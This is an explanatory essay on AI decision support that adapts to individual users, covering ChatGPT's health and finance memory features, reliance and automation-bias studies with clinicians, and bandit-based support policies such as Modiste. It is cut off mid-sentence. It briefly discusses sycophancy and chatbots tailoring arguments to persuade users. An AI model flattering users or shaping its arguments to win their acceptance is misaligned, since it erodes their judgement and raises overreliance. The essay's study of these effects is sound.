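# Responsibility and reliance when AI decision support adapts to individual users

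## What it means for decision support to adapt to its user

Decision support is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. Hospitals use it to flag patients whose condition may worsen, brokers use it to suggest portfolios, and since 2026 consumers in the United States have been able to connect their medical records and bank accounts to a chatbot and ask it for advice. Traditionally, such software gave every user the same output for the same case. Some newer systems build a profile of each user and change what advice they show, when they show it and the arguments they present for it. If a decision made with such help goes wrong, it is harder to say who should be held responsible, because another user might never have seen the same advice.

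Take two radiologists who read the same chest X-ray. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, suppose that one of them diagnoses better with a model's prediction on the screen, and the other with suggestions from senior colleagues. A system that had picked this up would show each of them a different kind of help. (The radiologists are an illustration. The 80 people on whom Bhatt and colleagues tried their software worked on picture-labelling and exam questions.)

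In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and then rank them again. The researchers chose in advance which ranking the AI would argue for. For half of the participants, the AI tailored the framing and emphasis of its arguments to their demographic details and values, without changing the recommendation or the evidence.

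In the X-ray example, each radiologist is a user, the person who receives the support and makes the decision. The patient is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. Someone who picks stocks for her own account is both user and decision subject. The user profile is what the system stores or infers about the user, such as skill, habits, values or a tendency to accept advice. A support policy is the system's rule for choosing what help to show each user in each case. Bhatt and colleagues represent it as a function that takes a case and returns a probability for each available form of support, and they personalize it by learning a separate function for each user.

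Decision support usually involves two kinds of organisation. The provider develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer, such as a hospital or bank, uses it. Both can have a say in whether the system adapts. For example, OpenAI provides ChatGPT for Healthcare to hospitals, and its *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the newer form of memory, which draws on past chats, stays off in that product until the hospital's administrators make it available. A pharmacist who signs up on her own for a related product, ChatGPT for Clinicians, has no deployer above her to make that choice.

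### What does not count as adaptation

Decision support adapts to its user when the system itself changes the support it gives because of the user profile. Vendors use the word "personalised" much more broadly.

A risk score that rises with the patient's age responds to the decision subject. A legal briefing on Mondaq lists the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System among emerging tools in Australian healthcare. The system scores patients' vital signs to predict a decline up to eight hours ahead. On that description, two nurses at the same bedside would see the same score. A system responds to its user if its output changes when a different clinician uses it for the same patient.

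Customisation is a change that the user chooses and sets. A doctor who mutes a drug-interaction alert has customised her system. If the system stops showing the alert because she has dismissed it forty times, the system has adapted. Her screen looks the same either way, but she can be expected to know that the alert is missing only if she muted it herself. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical search and decision-support platform for clinicians, offers customisation through Dotflows, which are reusable prompts that change how the tool responds. Clinicians can write their own or copy ones that colleagues have shared, and can set them as defaults for every query. The company says that Dotflows bring the platform closer to each clinician's preferences over time. They may well do so, but this is still customisation because the clinician makes the changes.

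Some updates change the system for every user. They involve no user profile, but they can be just as hard to notice as adaptation to individual users. Australia's *AI Clinical Use Guide*, as Mondaq summarises it, tells clinicians to keep monitoring what a tool does because its scope can "creep" with software upgrades. An update can also change how a system adapts, as happened with ChatGPT's health feature in 2026.

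### The case of a chatbot with memory

Swapping the clinician works as a test because the clinician using the system and the patient the advice is about are different people. With a consumer chatbot, the user is usually also the person the advice is about. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) shows two answers to one request for a plan to save a little more over the next few months. Without account data, the answer gives general tips, such as fewer takeaway meals and automatic transfers on payday. With account data, it starts from a salary of $110,000 and about $1,620 spent on dining and drinks between February and early May, and it sets monthly caps of $450 for dining and $300 for shopping.

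Rahman and colleagues read this pair as the same recommendation in two presentations, but the $450 cap is advice that the general answer does not contain. The cap is mostly not an adaptation to the user, though, because the spending totals behind it are facts about the decision subject, even when the user and the decision subject are the same person. If a daughter who manages her father's money asked the same question about his accounts, the cap should stay the same, because it follows from his income and spending. If anything should change, it is the part of the answer that depends on her, for example on how much she knows about budgeting or how readily she accepts a suggestion without checking it.

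A system can use the same information about a user in two ways. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT* gives the example of saving a user's wish to keep a minimum sum in a checking account. That wish limits what a sound plan can recommend. It also suggests that the user is cautious, and a system could use that to choose the arguments most likely to persuade her. Whether the system is adapting to the user or tailoring its advice to the subject therefore depends on how it uses the information.

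OpenAI's custom instructions are a form of customisation because the user writes them, and OpenAI says they apply to new conversations until the user changes, disables or removes them. Its memory feature is adaptation in the sense used here, because the system selects which stored details bear on a response. But OpenAI also lists custom instructions among the sources memory can draw on, so what the user wrote as customisation can later be used in the system's profile of the user.

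A user can only roughly tell how her profile affected an answer. In ChatGPT, she can ask the question again in a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option, which leaves out memories, custom instructions and plugins, but this also removes the facts of the case. If she typed those facts back in, the remaining difference between the answers would be due more to her profile, although a chatbot's answers also vary from one run to the next.

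### What can adapt

A decision support system can adapt how it presents its advice, how it explains it, or the advice itself. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of how to present a language model's analysis of AI recommendations, cites earlier examples of the first two. Ma and colleagues estimated how likely the human and the model each were to be right about a case and varied the presentation of the model's recommendation accordingly. Lai and colleagues highlighted the parts of an explanation that matched the user's own reasoning. Adaptation goes furthest when the advice itself changes, as in the demonstrations in OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, where a request for a trip plan produces a different itinerary once the system has stored the user's interests.

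| What adapts | What two users with the same case might see | Where the example comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether advice appears | One sees a model's prediction; the other decides alone | Bhatt and colleagues, experiment |
| Timing | One sees the advice at once; the other only after recording a first judgement | Constructed illustration |
| Form | One sees a model's prediction; the other sees how several experts labelled the case | Bhatt and colleagues, experiment |
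| Explanation | Each sees highlighted the reasons that match his or her own | Lai and colleagues, cited in *From Text to Trust* |
| Framing of arguments | Each hears the same ranking of stocks defended with a different emphasis | Rahman and colleagues, experiment |
| The recommendation itself | One gets a general sightseeing plan; the other gets a day of wildlife parks | OpenAI, product demonstration |

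In the first five rows, the system can give every user the same underlying recommendation. An inspector who checked only whether that recommendation was correct would miss the differences in presentation, even if those differences led two users to opposite decisions.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish two ways a chatbot can adapt to its user. Style-based personalisation tailors its communication style to the user's personality. Context-based personalisation tailors the framing and emphasis of its arguments to the user's demographics and values. Because a system can do either without the other, their experiment varied the two independently.

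Medicine and consumer finance differ most in the last row. An investor who cannot afford losses needs a different portfolio from one who can, so it may be right for a recommendation to vary between investors. But a patient's best treatment rarely depends on which doctor is using the system. There are exceptions, such as when a surgeon is far better at one of two suitable operations, but it would be hard to justify a system that recommended different drugs for the same patient because one doctor prefers newer drugs. A related failure is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or favour the user's views at the expense of accuracy.

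### Where the profile comes from

Users directly provide some of the information in their profiles. ChatGPT's health feature lets people enter and correct their conditions, medications and family history, and its finance feature can store things they mention, such as that they are saving for a car.

Other signals come from observing the user. Modiste, software built by Bhatt and colleagues, starts with no information about a new user. After each case, it records which form of help the person received and whether their answer was right, and a learning algorithm uses that record to choose the next form of help. Modiste therefore needs the correct answer soon after each case. This is easy to get for a labelled picture but much harder for a diagnosis or an investment, where the outcome may take years to show.

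A system may also infer from past conversations that a user lives in a certain area, or from a run of accepted suggestions that she seldom checks them. ChatGPT's memory has moved toward such inference. According to OpenAI, the saved memories of April 2024 relied on strong cues, such as an explicit instruction to remember a trip. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that creates memories from the chat history. The 2026 version builds on that process and also revises memories as time passes, so that a trip planned for July is later recorded as a trip taken in July.

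People can fairly easily correct information they stated themselves, because they know they said it, but information the system inferred is harder to contest. ChatGPT shows users an editable summary of what it has stored, but OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may omit details and that the list of sources under a response may not show every factor that shaped the response.

### Products in late 2026

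OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*. Users could connect medical records and wellness apps, and the feature kept separate memories. Other chats could inform health conversations, but health information would never pass into other chats. By late 2026 this had changed. OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* describes a version that lets US users on plans from Free to Pro ask about their connected data anywhere in ChatGPT. Conversations that use this data can now create memories that personalise later chats, although the synced records do not create memories directly. Users of the new version who want their health memories kept apart, as they were by default in January, have to set up a separate project for them.

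The health feature also sends unprompted updates, for example when new records arrive or Apple Health data shows a new trend. As OpenAI describes it, changes in the patient's data trigger these updates, so their timing only appears adaptive. OpenAI says the feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but it is still decision support as defined here because it can inform a person's decision about whether to see a doctor.

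ChatGPT for Clinicians, whose launch Quartz (2026) reported in April, is free for verified physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists in the United States. It offers clinical search with citations, document drafting, reusable workflows and memory. The user and the decision subject are again different people, so a memory about the clinician can affect the care of a patient who has never used the product.

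OpenAI's launch post shows that a preview of ChatGPT's personal finance feature opened to US subscribers on the Pro plan on May 15, 2026. Rahman and colleagues date the feature to June 2026, but OpenAI only extended it to the Plus plan that month, on June 25. By late 2026 it had also reached Free and Go users. Users can link bank accounts through the data service Plaid and, separately, a credit report from Experian. "Financial memories" store goals, debts and other context that users share in conversation, and users can view or delete these entries. The system cannot move money or make trades. OpenAI says that it is not a fiduciary or a registered investment adviser. The legal weight of this disclaimer depends on financial regulation.

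At launch, the company reported that its default model scored 79 out of 100 on an internal benchmark that combines response accuracy and response quality, as graded by finance professionals. The benchmark does not measure whether people with connected accounts go on to make better decisions.

OpenAI's descriptions of these features cover the user's goals, preferences, constraints and personal circumstances. They do not mention estimates of how skilled the user is or how readily she accepts advice. Much of the research on adaptive support concerns profiles built from such estimates, so its findings are not direct evidence about these products, and applying them requires further argument.

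### Responsibility, liability and accountability

OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* states that clinicians "remain responsible for all care decisions", and the finance feature has a similar sentence about users' financial decisions. "Responsible" can mean several things there. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for an outcome. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. These can fall on different parties. For example, a hospital may owe a patient compensation for an error for which no individual deserves blame, while only the provider can explain why the doctor saw one piece of advice and not another.

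## Appropriate reliance, overreliance and how they are measured

How much blame a doctor deserves for following bad advice depends partly on how she treats advice in general. If she accepts whatever the system recommends, she has less of an excuse than a colleague who checks every recommendation and misses one error. It also matters whether the advice changed her mind, because she might have made the same mistake without it. Researchers have several measures relevant to both questions, but the studies in this section applied them to systems that did not adapt to the user, so any implications for adaptive systems have to be inferred.

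Trust is an attitude toward a system, and reliance is acting on its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people making decisions with AI and notes that trust and reliance can diverge. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with her, without ever assessing its advice, or may distrust a system and have to rely on it anyway.

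In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 online participants diagnose an invented bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with AI advice. Some participants read that the disease was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if they made too many mistakes. The others read that it was mild, and had £1.50 at stake. With AI support, the high-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis but accepted more wrong advice. The median trust score was 3.38 in both groups, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed this difference in reliance.

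### Four outcomes and two rates

Advice can be right or wrong, and the user can accept or reject it.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that users accept, and the underreliance rate is the share of right advice that they reject. The two rates have different denominators, so one can change without the other. Johnson counts wrong final decisions instead of acceptances, which gives the same result when a creature is either healthy or ill. With more than two possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer.

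A raw acceptance rate combines acceptance of right advice with acceptance of wrong advice. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the advice is right in 80 of 100 cases. A user who accepts 64 pieces of right advice and 8 of wrong advice has an acceptance rate of 72% and gets 76 cases right. A user who accepts 72 pieces of right advice and none of wrong advice has the same rate but gets 92 cases right. A user who accepts 52 pieces of right advice and all 20 of wrong advice also has the same rate but gets only 52 cases right.

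Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* that there is no agreed normal acceptance rate. They list several tests that researchers use for excessive reliance. One is whether the user accepts advice more often than the system is right. By this test, no one in the example above relies too much on the system, because their 72% acceptance rate is below the system's 80% accuracy. That includes the person who accepted every piece of wrong advice. Another test is whether the user accepts wrong advice more often than right advice. This test would identify her reliance as excessive, but not that of someone who accepts 70% of wrong advice and more than 70% of right advice. Reporting the overreliance and underreliance rates separately is more informative.

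### How tailoring can raise accuracy and overreliance together

An invented example shows why this matters for adaptive systems. The user who gets 76 cases right accepts 80% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice. When the system begins to tailor its arguments to her, she finds it more persuasive and accepts 95% of right advice and 70% of wrong advice.

Suppose the advice is right in a share *p* of cases, and a user accepts a share *a* of the right advice and a share *w* of the wrong advice. Her accuracy is then *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*). The first term is the share of cases in which she accepts right advice, and the second is the share in which she rejects wrong advice.

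| Advice is right in | Cases she gets right before tailoring | Cases she gets right after tailoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 of 100 cases | 64 + 12 = 76 | 76 + 6 = 82 |
| 60 of 100 cases | 48 + 24 = 72 | 57 + 12 = 69 |

When the advice is right in 80 cases, tailoring improves her score by six points, but only because she defers more to a system that is usually right. Her overreliance rate rises from 40% to 70%. The gap between her acceptance rates for good and bad advice narrows from 40 points to 25, which means she has become worse at telling the two apart.

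If the advice gets worse and she doesn't change how she treats it, tailoring leaves her worse off than before. Tailoring raises her accuracy by 15 points when the advice is right and lowers it by 30 points when it is wrong, so it helps only if the advice is right more than two-thirds of the time. At exactly two-thirds, she gets about 73 cases right with or without tailoring.

Systems do degrade this much. The model in Johnson's experiment correctly diagnosed 90% of creatures when they resembled its training images, and 69% when their positions varied more widely. A user who noticed the drop would probably become more cautious and lose less than in the example. But she would need feedback to notice it, and feedback is often slow in medicine and investing.

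The example also weights all errors equally. When the advice is right in 80 cases, tailoring means she rejects right advice 4 times instead of 16, but accepts wrong advice 14 times instead of 8. If accepting wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, she is worse off after tailoring, even though the system hasn't degraded. A provider that tested only the accuracy of final decisions would record an improvement.

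### What the user's first answer adds

A doctor who reaches a diagnosis on her own and then sees the same diagnosis from an AI system accepts the advice without having relied on it. Researchers separate agreement from influence by asking people to decide alone, showing them the advice and letting them decide again. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure.

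Two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 use only cases in which the advice contradicts the user's first answer:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) takes the cases in which she was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of those cases in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) takes the cases in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of those cases in which she kept her answer.

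A user with perfect judgement about advice would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. In Johnson's study, the median RAIR was 0.61 in the low-stakes group and 0.67 in the high-stakes group, and the median RSR was 0.42 and 0.33 respectively. Neither difference between the groups was statistically significant. The RSR medians mean that in both groups the typical participant gave up a right answer more often than not when the AI contradicted it.

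These measures bear more directly on responsibility than the overreliance rate does. If a doctor starts with the wrong diagnosis, and keeps it after the system recommends the same one, her final decision counts as overreliance in the table of four outcomes. But the advice didn't cause her error, though it may have kept her from reconsidering. If she starts with the right diagnosis and abandons it for the system's wrong one, the advice did cause the error.

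A changed answer doesn't show why the person changed it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for revising their readings of mammograms after seeing AI output. The reasons were divided fairly evenly between the AI pointing to a finding they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. Residents who looked again at the image and residents who simply deferred would get the same RAIR and RSR if their answers changed in the same way.

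Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice also changes the behaviour researchers are trying to measure. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. People who answer first may therefore rely on the advice less than they would in a clinic where the recommendation is already on the screen.

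The first answer is not always independent of the system either. Vicente et al. (2025) had 86 medical students classify simulated tissue samples, some with help from a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type of case. After the help stopped, those students kept making more errors on that type of case than students who had never had help. A doctor who has used a system for months may likewise repeat its mistakes in her "unaided" answers.

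A high overreliance rate isn't proof of carelessness either. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) gives a theoretical example in which the AI's answer is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and a user can do no better than accept it unchecked. Her average score on the paper's overreliance measure, which weights errors by severity, is still 0.15. She sometimes accepts wrong advice because she has no better option when she decides. To show that she relied on the system too much, one would have to show that she could have known better or that checking would have been worth the effort.

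### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested for it in 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an estimate from a working AI detector on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least that share of tumour cells.

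The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Their mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert moved to the AI's side of the 25% line. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38.

Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assisted estimates, which Rosbach and colleagues report as the rate of automation bias. The overreliance rate as defined above would be higher, because it divides by only the estimates for which the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. Experts who estimate the same image twice won't always give the same number, and no group in the experiment did the second round without AI.

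An expert can also move only part of the way toward the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice, which is the change in the user's estimate divided by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. If a pathologist first says 20%, sees the AI's 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. If the true figure is 20%, the advice has moved her from a correct estimate to one above the 25% threshold.

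Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced experts' final estimates almost as strongly as their own first estimates did, with regression coefficients of 0.44 and 0.55 respectively. They call this anchoring, giving too much weight to a figure one has seen. The AI's coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the countdown. Experts abandoned correct answers in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases rose from 19 points to 28 with it.

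Moving halfway toward advice is roughly the right response to an independent opinion as good as one's own. More worryingly, the experts also moved toward the AI's poor estimates, although they gave those less weight.

Trials with language models have tested reliance on wrong advice more directly, because the researchers planted the errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports one such trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025.

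In this trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half saw unmodified recommendations, and the other half saw recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Blinded reviewers scored diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% for the physicians with error-free advice and 73.3% for those with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

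The loss on the flawed cases alone was probably larger, since the average also includes three cases without planted errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial compares wrong advice with right advice and can't show how the physicians would have done alone. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that allows that comparison. Right advice greatly improved their decisions, and wrong advice made their decisions less accurate than they were without help.

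A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce this harm. 72 AI-trained physicians received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. This second group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light varied by case but not by physician, so the system did not adapt to the user. The trial reports a single score for all six cases, which doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice and how much from accepting more of the right advice.

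### How much doctors differ

The best-known evidence that some doctors are more susceptible than others to wrong AI suggestions is a mammography experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to establish the system's credibility and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

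The three groups were almost equally good when the suggestions were right. A hospital that looked only at those cases would have had no reason to think its junior radiologists needed different help. The size of the drop may differ in real clinics, where readers would be using a deployed product instead of a simulated one.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found an even sharper divide by experience, in a much smaller experiment with nine readers and 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected readers fully in this experiment but only partly in the other, so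 years of practice would be at best a rough guide to how much protection a particular doctor needs.

Rosbach and colleagues measured the pathologists' reliance on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). Without time pressure, the experts averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.13, although some of that spread must be chance because each expert's score rests on about ten images. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience. It was also slightly lower among experts who felt confident working alone, and higher among those who felt confident working with the AI. A system that checked doctors less when they felt confident in their assisted decisions could therefore reduce checking where more is needed, because those doctors tend to rely more on the AI.

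Lower reliance can also mean rejecting good advice. The experienced pathologists gave the AI's estimates less weight overall, presumably including the good ones. The trade magazine Medical Economics reports that people tend to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians. If so, a warning that helps a junior doctor reject wrong advice could also lead a senior colleague to reject more of the right advice.

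The main argument for adapting support to the individual is that people make different mistakes with advice, so the same help will suit some of them badly. Fischer (2024), in *Calibrating Reliance on Decision Support Systems*, proposes a system that questions doctors about its recommendations and could tailor the questions to their expertise. It might require a novice to explain how a recommendation follows from the patient's data, and ask an experienced doctor questions that encourage her to form her own view. The medical experiments above show that doctors differ, which is a reason to try such tailoring, but none of them tested whether it works.

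To adapt well, a system would need to know how an individual doctor responds to wrong advice, which is hard to measure. Rosbach and colleagues recorded 38 harmful reversals among 28 experts, an average of about 1.4 each. Measurement gets harder as systems improve, because they give wrong advice less often. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a doctor working alone would be right in eight of the other ten. Her RSR depends on those eight cases. If she kept her answer in four of them, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. A hospital could collect more data by planting errors, as the trials did, but it could only do this safely in practice cases, where a doctor may be more suspicious than on an ordinary shift.

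## How a system learns which help to give each person

A system can choose help for a doctor without knowing why she makes mistakes. It can try several forms of help, count her errors under each and then favour the one with the fewest. Bhatt and colleagues' software, Modiste, learns this way from a single user while she works. Other researchers have used earlier users' decisions to work out a support policy in advance, or have shown new users deliberately wrong advice to find out who accepts it. All these adaptive systems were tested on online participants in the experiments below, not on doctors or financial advisers. The one experiment here with clinicians used a system that withheld some of its advice but did not adapt to the individual.

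### Choosing help as a bandit problem

Modiste treats the choice of help as a contextual bandit problem. The term "bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines can learn what each one pays only by playing it, and loses money on the poor ones in the process. In Modiste, the machines are the available forms of support, such as a model's prediction, the consensus of several experts or no help at all. "Contextual" means that the best choice can depend on the case. If the system shows a radiologist the model's prediction, it learns whether she was right with that help, but not whether she would have been right without it.

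Each wrong final answer counts as a loss of 1 and each right answer as 0. Let *r*(*A*, *x*) be the probability that this particular user gets case *x* wrong when she sees support *A*, and let *π*(*A* | *x*) be the probability that the policy shows her that support. Her expected loss under the policy is then

*L*(*π*) = the average over all cases *x* of Σ *π*(*A* | *x*) · *r*(*A*, *x*),

where the sum runs over the forms of support. Suppose she gets 30% of a certain type of X-ray wrong with the model's prediction and 10% wrong with suggestions from senior colleagues. A policy that tosses a coin between the two gives her an expected loss of 20% on those X-rays, and a policy that always shows the colleagues' suggestions gives her 10%. Since the choice for one case does not affect the loss on any other, the best policy shows her, in each case, the form of support under which she errs least.

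Choosing which help to give a user would be easy if their error rate under each form of support were known. These rates are unknown for a new user, so Modiste starts every estimate at 0.5. After each answer, it re-estimates the rates from its record of the user's cases, and its policy uses the new estimates to choose help for the next case.

Bhatt and colleagues tried two ways to estimate a user's error under each form of support. One, an existing algorithm called LinUCB, assumes that the error is a linear function of the numbers that describe the case. The other finds the most similar cases in the user's own record and takes the share the user got wrong under each form of support. Both need a measure of similarity. In the experiments, software placed each picture or question on a two-dimensional map, and cases counted as similar if they lay close together.

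### One nearest-neighbour choice, worked through

Suppose a radiologist has used the system for a few dozen cases, and a new chest X-ray arrives. The system finds the eight most similar X-rays in her record and groups them by the kind of help she received on each.

| Help she saw | Similar cases | Errors | Estimated error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's prediction | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Senior colleagues' suggestions | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
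| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest estimate is for no help, so the system leaves her to read the X-ray alone. She gets it wrong.

Now an almost identical X-ray arrives. The case she has just misread joins the eight nearest neighbours, replacing the least similar one. Suppose that in the replaced case she had seen her colleagues' suggestions and made an error. Her estimated error then rises to 0.5 with no help, falls to 0.5 with her colleagues' suggestions, and stays at 0.25 with the model's prediction. This time the system shows her the prediction.

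The estimate of zero came from a single case that she may have got right by luck. The system corrected the estimate quickly, but only because it detected a mistake she made, and in a clinic that mistake would have been about a patient.

### Why the system must sometimes try something else

Bad luck can mislead the system for longer than good luck. If the radiologist happened to err the first two times she saw her colleagues' suggestions, her estimated error rate with that support would be 1. A system that always chose the support with the lowest estimate might then never show it again, and so never collect the evidence to correct the estimate. Bandit algorithms avoid this by exploring: they sometimes choose a form of support because they have little data on it.

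LinUCB explores by giving a bonus to forms of support it has rarely shown in similar cases. In the simplest situation, where all cases look alike, the bonus after *n* showings is 1/√(1 + *n*) at the setting Bhatt et al. used. Suppose the system has shown the model's prediction 24 times, with an estimated error of 0.30, and colleagues' suggestions only 3 times, with an estimated error of 0.45. Subtracting the bonuses of 0.20 and 0.50 from these errors gives 0.10 for the prediction and −0.05 for the suggestions, which is lower, so the system shows the suggestions again.

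The rule in the paper's main text adds the bonus to the estimated error and picks the form of support with the lowest sum. With a positive bonus, the sums would be 0.50 and 0.95, and the rule would stay with the prediction. It would avoid the forms of support whose error estimates were least certain, which is the opposite of exploration. The detailed algorithm in the appendix correctly subtracts the bonus, so the plus sign is either a mistake or a convention in which the bonus is negative.

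The nearest-neighbour version has no bonus. In the human experiments, it chose help at random for the first 25 cases and about one time in ten after that. For the first quarter of a 100-picture session, the system therefore did not use what it had learned.

### Where Modiste helped and where it did not

Personalising can help only if the best form of support varies. Before the main experiment, Bhatt and colleagues recorded 20 people's error rates under different kinds of help and built simulated users from them. Some simulated users did about equally well with any kind of help, and a learned policy did not improve their results. Others needed different help for different cases. In a picture-labelling task, the nearest-neighbour version of the learned policy brought these users to within 8 percentage points of their lowest possible error rate. A population-wide policy, which took a majority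 vote among ten learned policies, left them 15 points above it.

Of the 80 people in the main experiment, 30 labelled 100 small pictures of birds, cats, deer, frogs and horses. The researchers degraded every picture except the birds. They made the model's prediction right only for cats and deer and the human consensus informative only for horses and frogs, so participants needed different help for different animals. Over the last ten pictures, people with the nearest-neighbour version made significantly fewer errors than people under any other policy, including the population-wide one.

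This result is weaker evidence for personalising than it seems. By design, almost everyone needed the same help with the same animal, so a policy that suited one participant would have suited the next. The nearest-neighbour version probably won because it matched help to pictures better, not because it detected differences between people. Each policy also had only five participants.

The other 50 participants, ten under each policy, answered 60 exam questions, where larger individual differences were likely. They could see answers from a language model that was right on 29% of the questions in elementary mathematics and on 87% to 91% in biology, computer science and US foreign policy. Both versions of Modiste led to fewer errors than working alone. The learned policies differed from person to person, and Modiste often hid the model's answers to mathematics questions from people who were good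 at mathematics. Scores varied less between participants than when everyone saw every answer, but neither version did better on average, because most participants were better off seeing the model's answers.

Modiste also worked less well for people who relied on help badly. Bhatt and colleagues calculated how often each participant agreed with right help and disagreed with wrong help. In the exam task, people who did this less often made more errors under their learned policies, with correlations of −0.47 and −0.59 for the two versions. Part of that link is automatic, since accepting wrong answers produces errors under any policy. But the link also points to a gap in Modiste's records, which show that a user was wrong with the model's answer on the screen but not whether she would have been right without it. One participant wrote of having trusted the AI too much "instead of thinking the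 answer through". A system could respond by hiding the model's answers from such a user or making her commit to an answer first, but it can choose only among the forms of help its designers supplied.

### Rewarding what the user learns

A bandit algorithm scores help by the user's next answer, so it misses longer-term effects on learning. A trainee who is always shown the right diagnosis may make good decisions this year and still be unable to read a scan alone next year. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) looked for support policies that would also help users learn.

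Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for choosing a sequence of actions when an early action can affect later results. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns from stored data before anyone uses the system. This avoids trying out poor policies on new users but requires records of what earlier users did with every form of help.

The researchers asked online participants which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. For example, someone who wants to become more flexible should do pilates rather than run. In the data-collection study, 142 people answered 24 such questions, and the researchers varied the help they received largely at random among four options: no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or the same recommendation and explanation only if the participant asked for them. Participants also took short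 tests without help before, between and after the assisted questions.

The policy could respond to five facts: whether the user tended to enjoy effortful thinking, which concept the question tested, whether the AI was right, how well the user had done on that concept so far, and how much the user knew at the start. The researchers measured the first, a personality trait called need for cognition, with four questionnaire items and divided it into low and high. Four concepts and two levels for each of the other facts make 64 possible situations. With four forms of help in each, the system had to estimate 256 values from about 3,400 decisions, or roughly 13 decisions per value.

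The reward was (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*, where *p* is 1 if the user answers the current question correctly, and *d* is 1 if she later answers a test question on the same concept correctly without help. The designer chooses *λ* between 0 and 1 to set how much learning counts. Because the data were complete, the researchers could look up each later test answer and credit it to the help the participant had received with that concept.

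They then used Q-learning, which updates the value of each form of help in each situation by the rule

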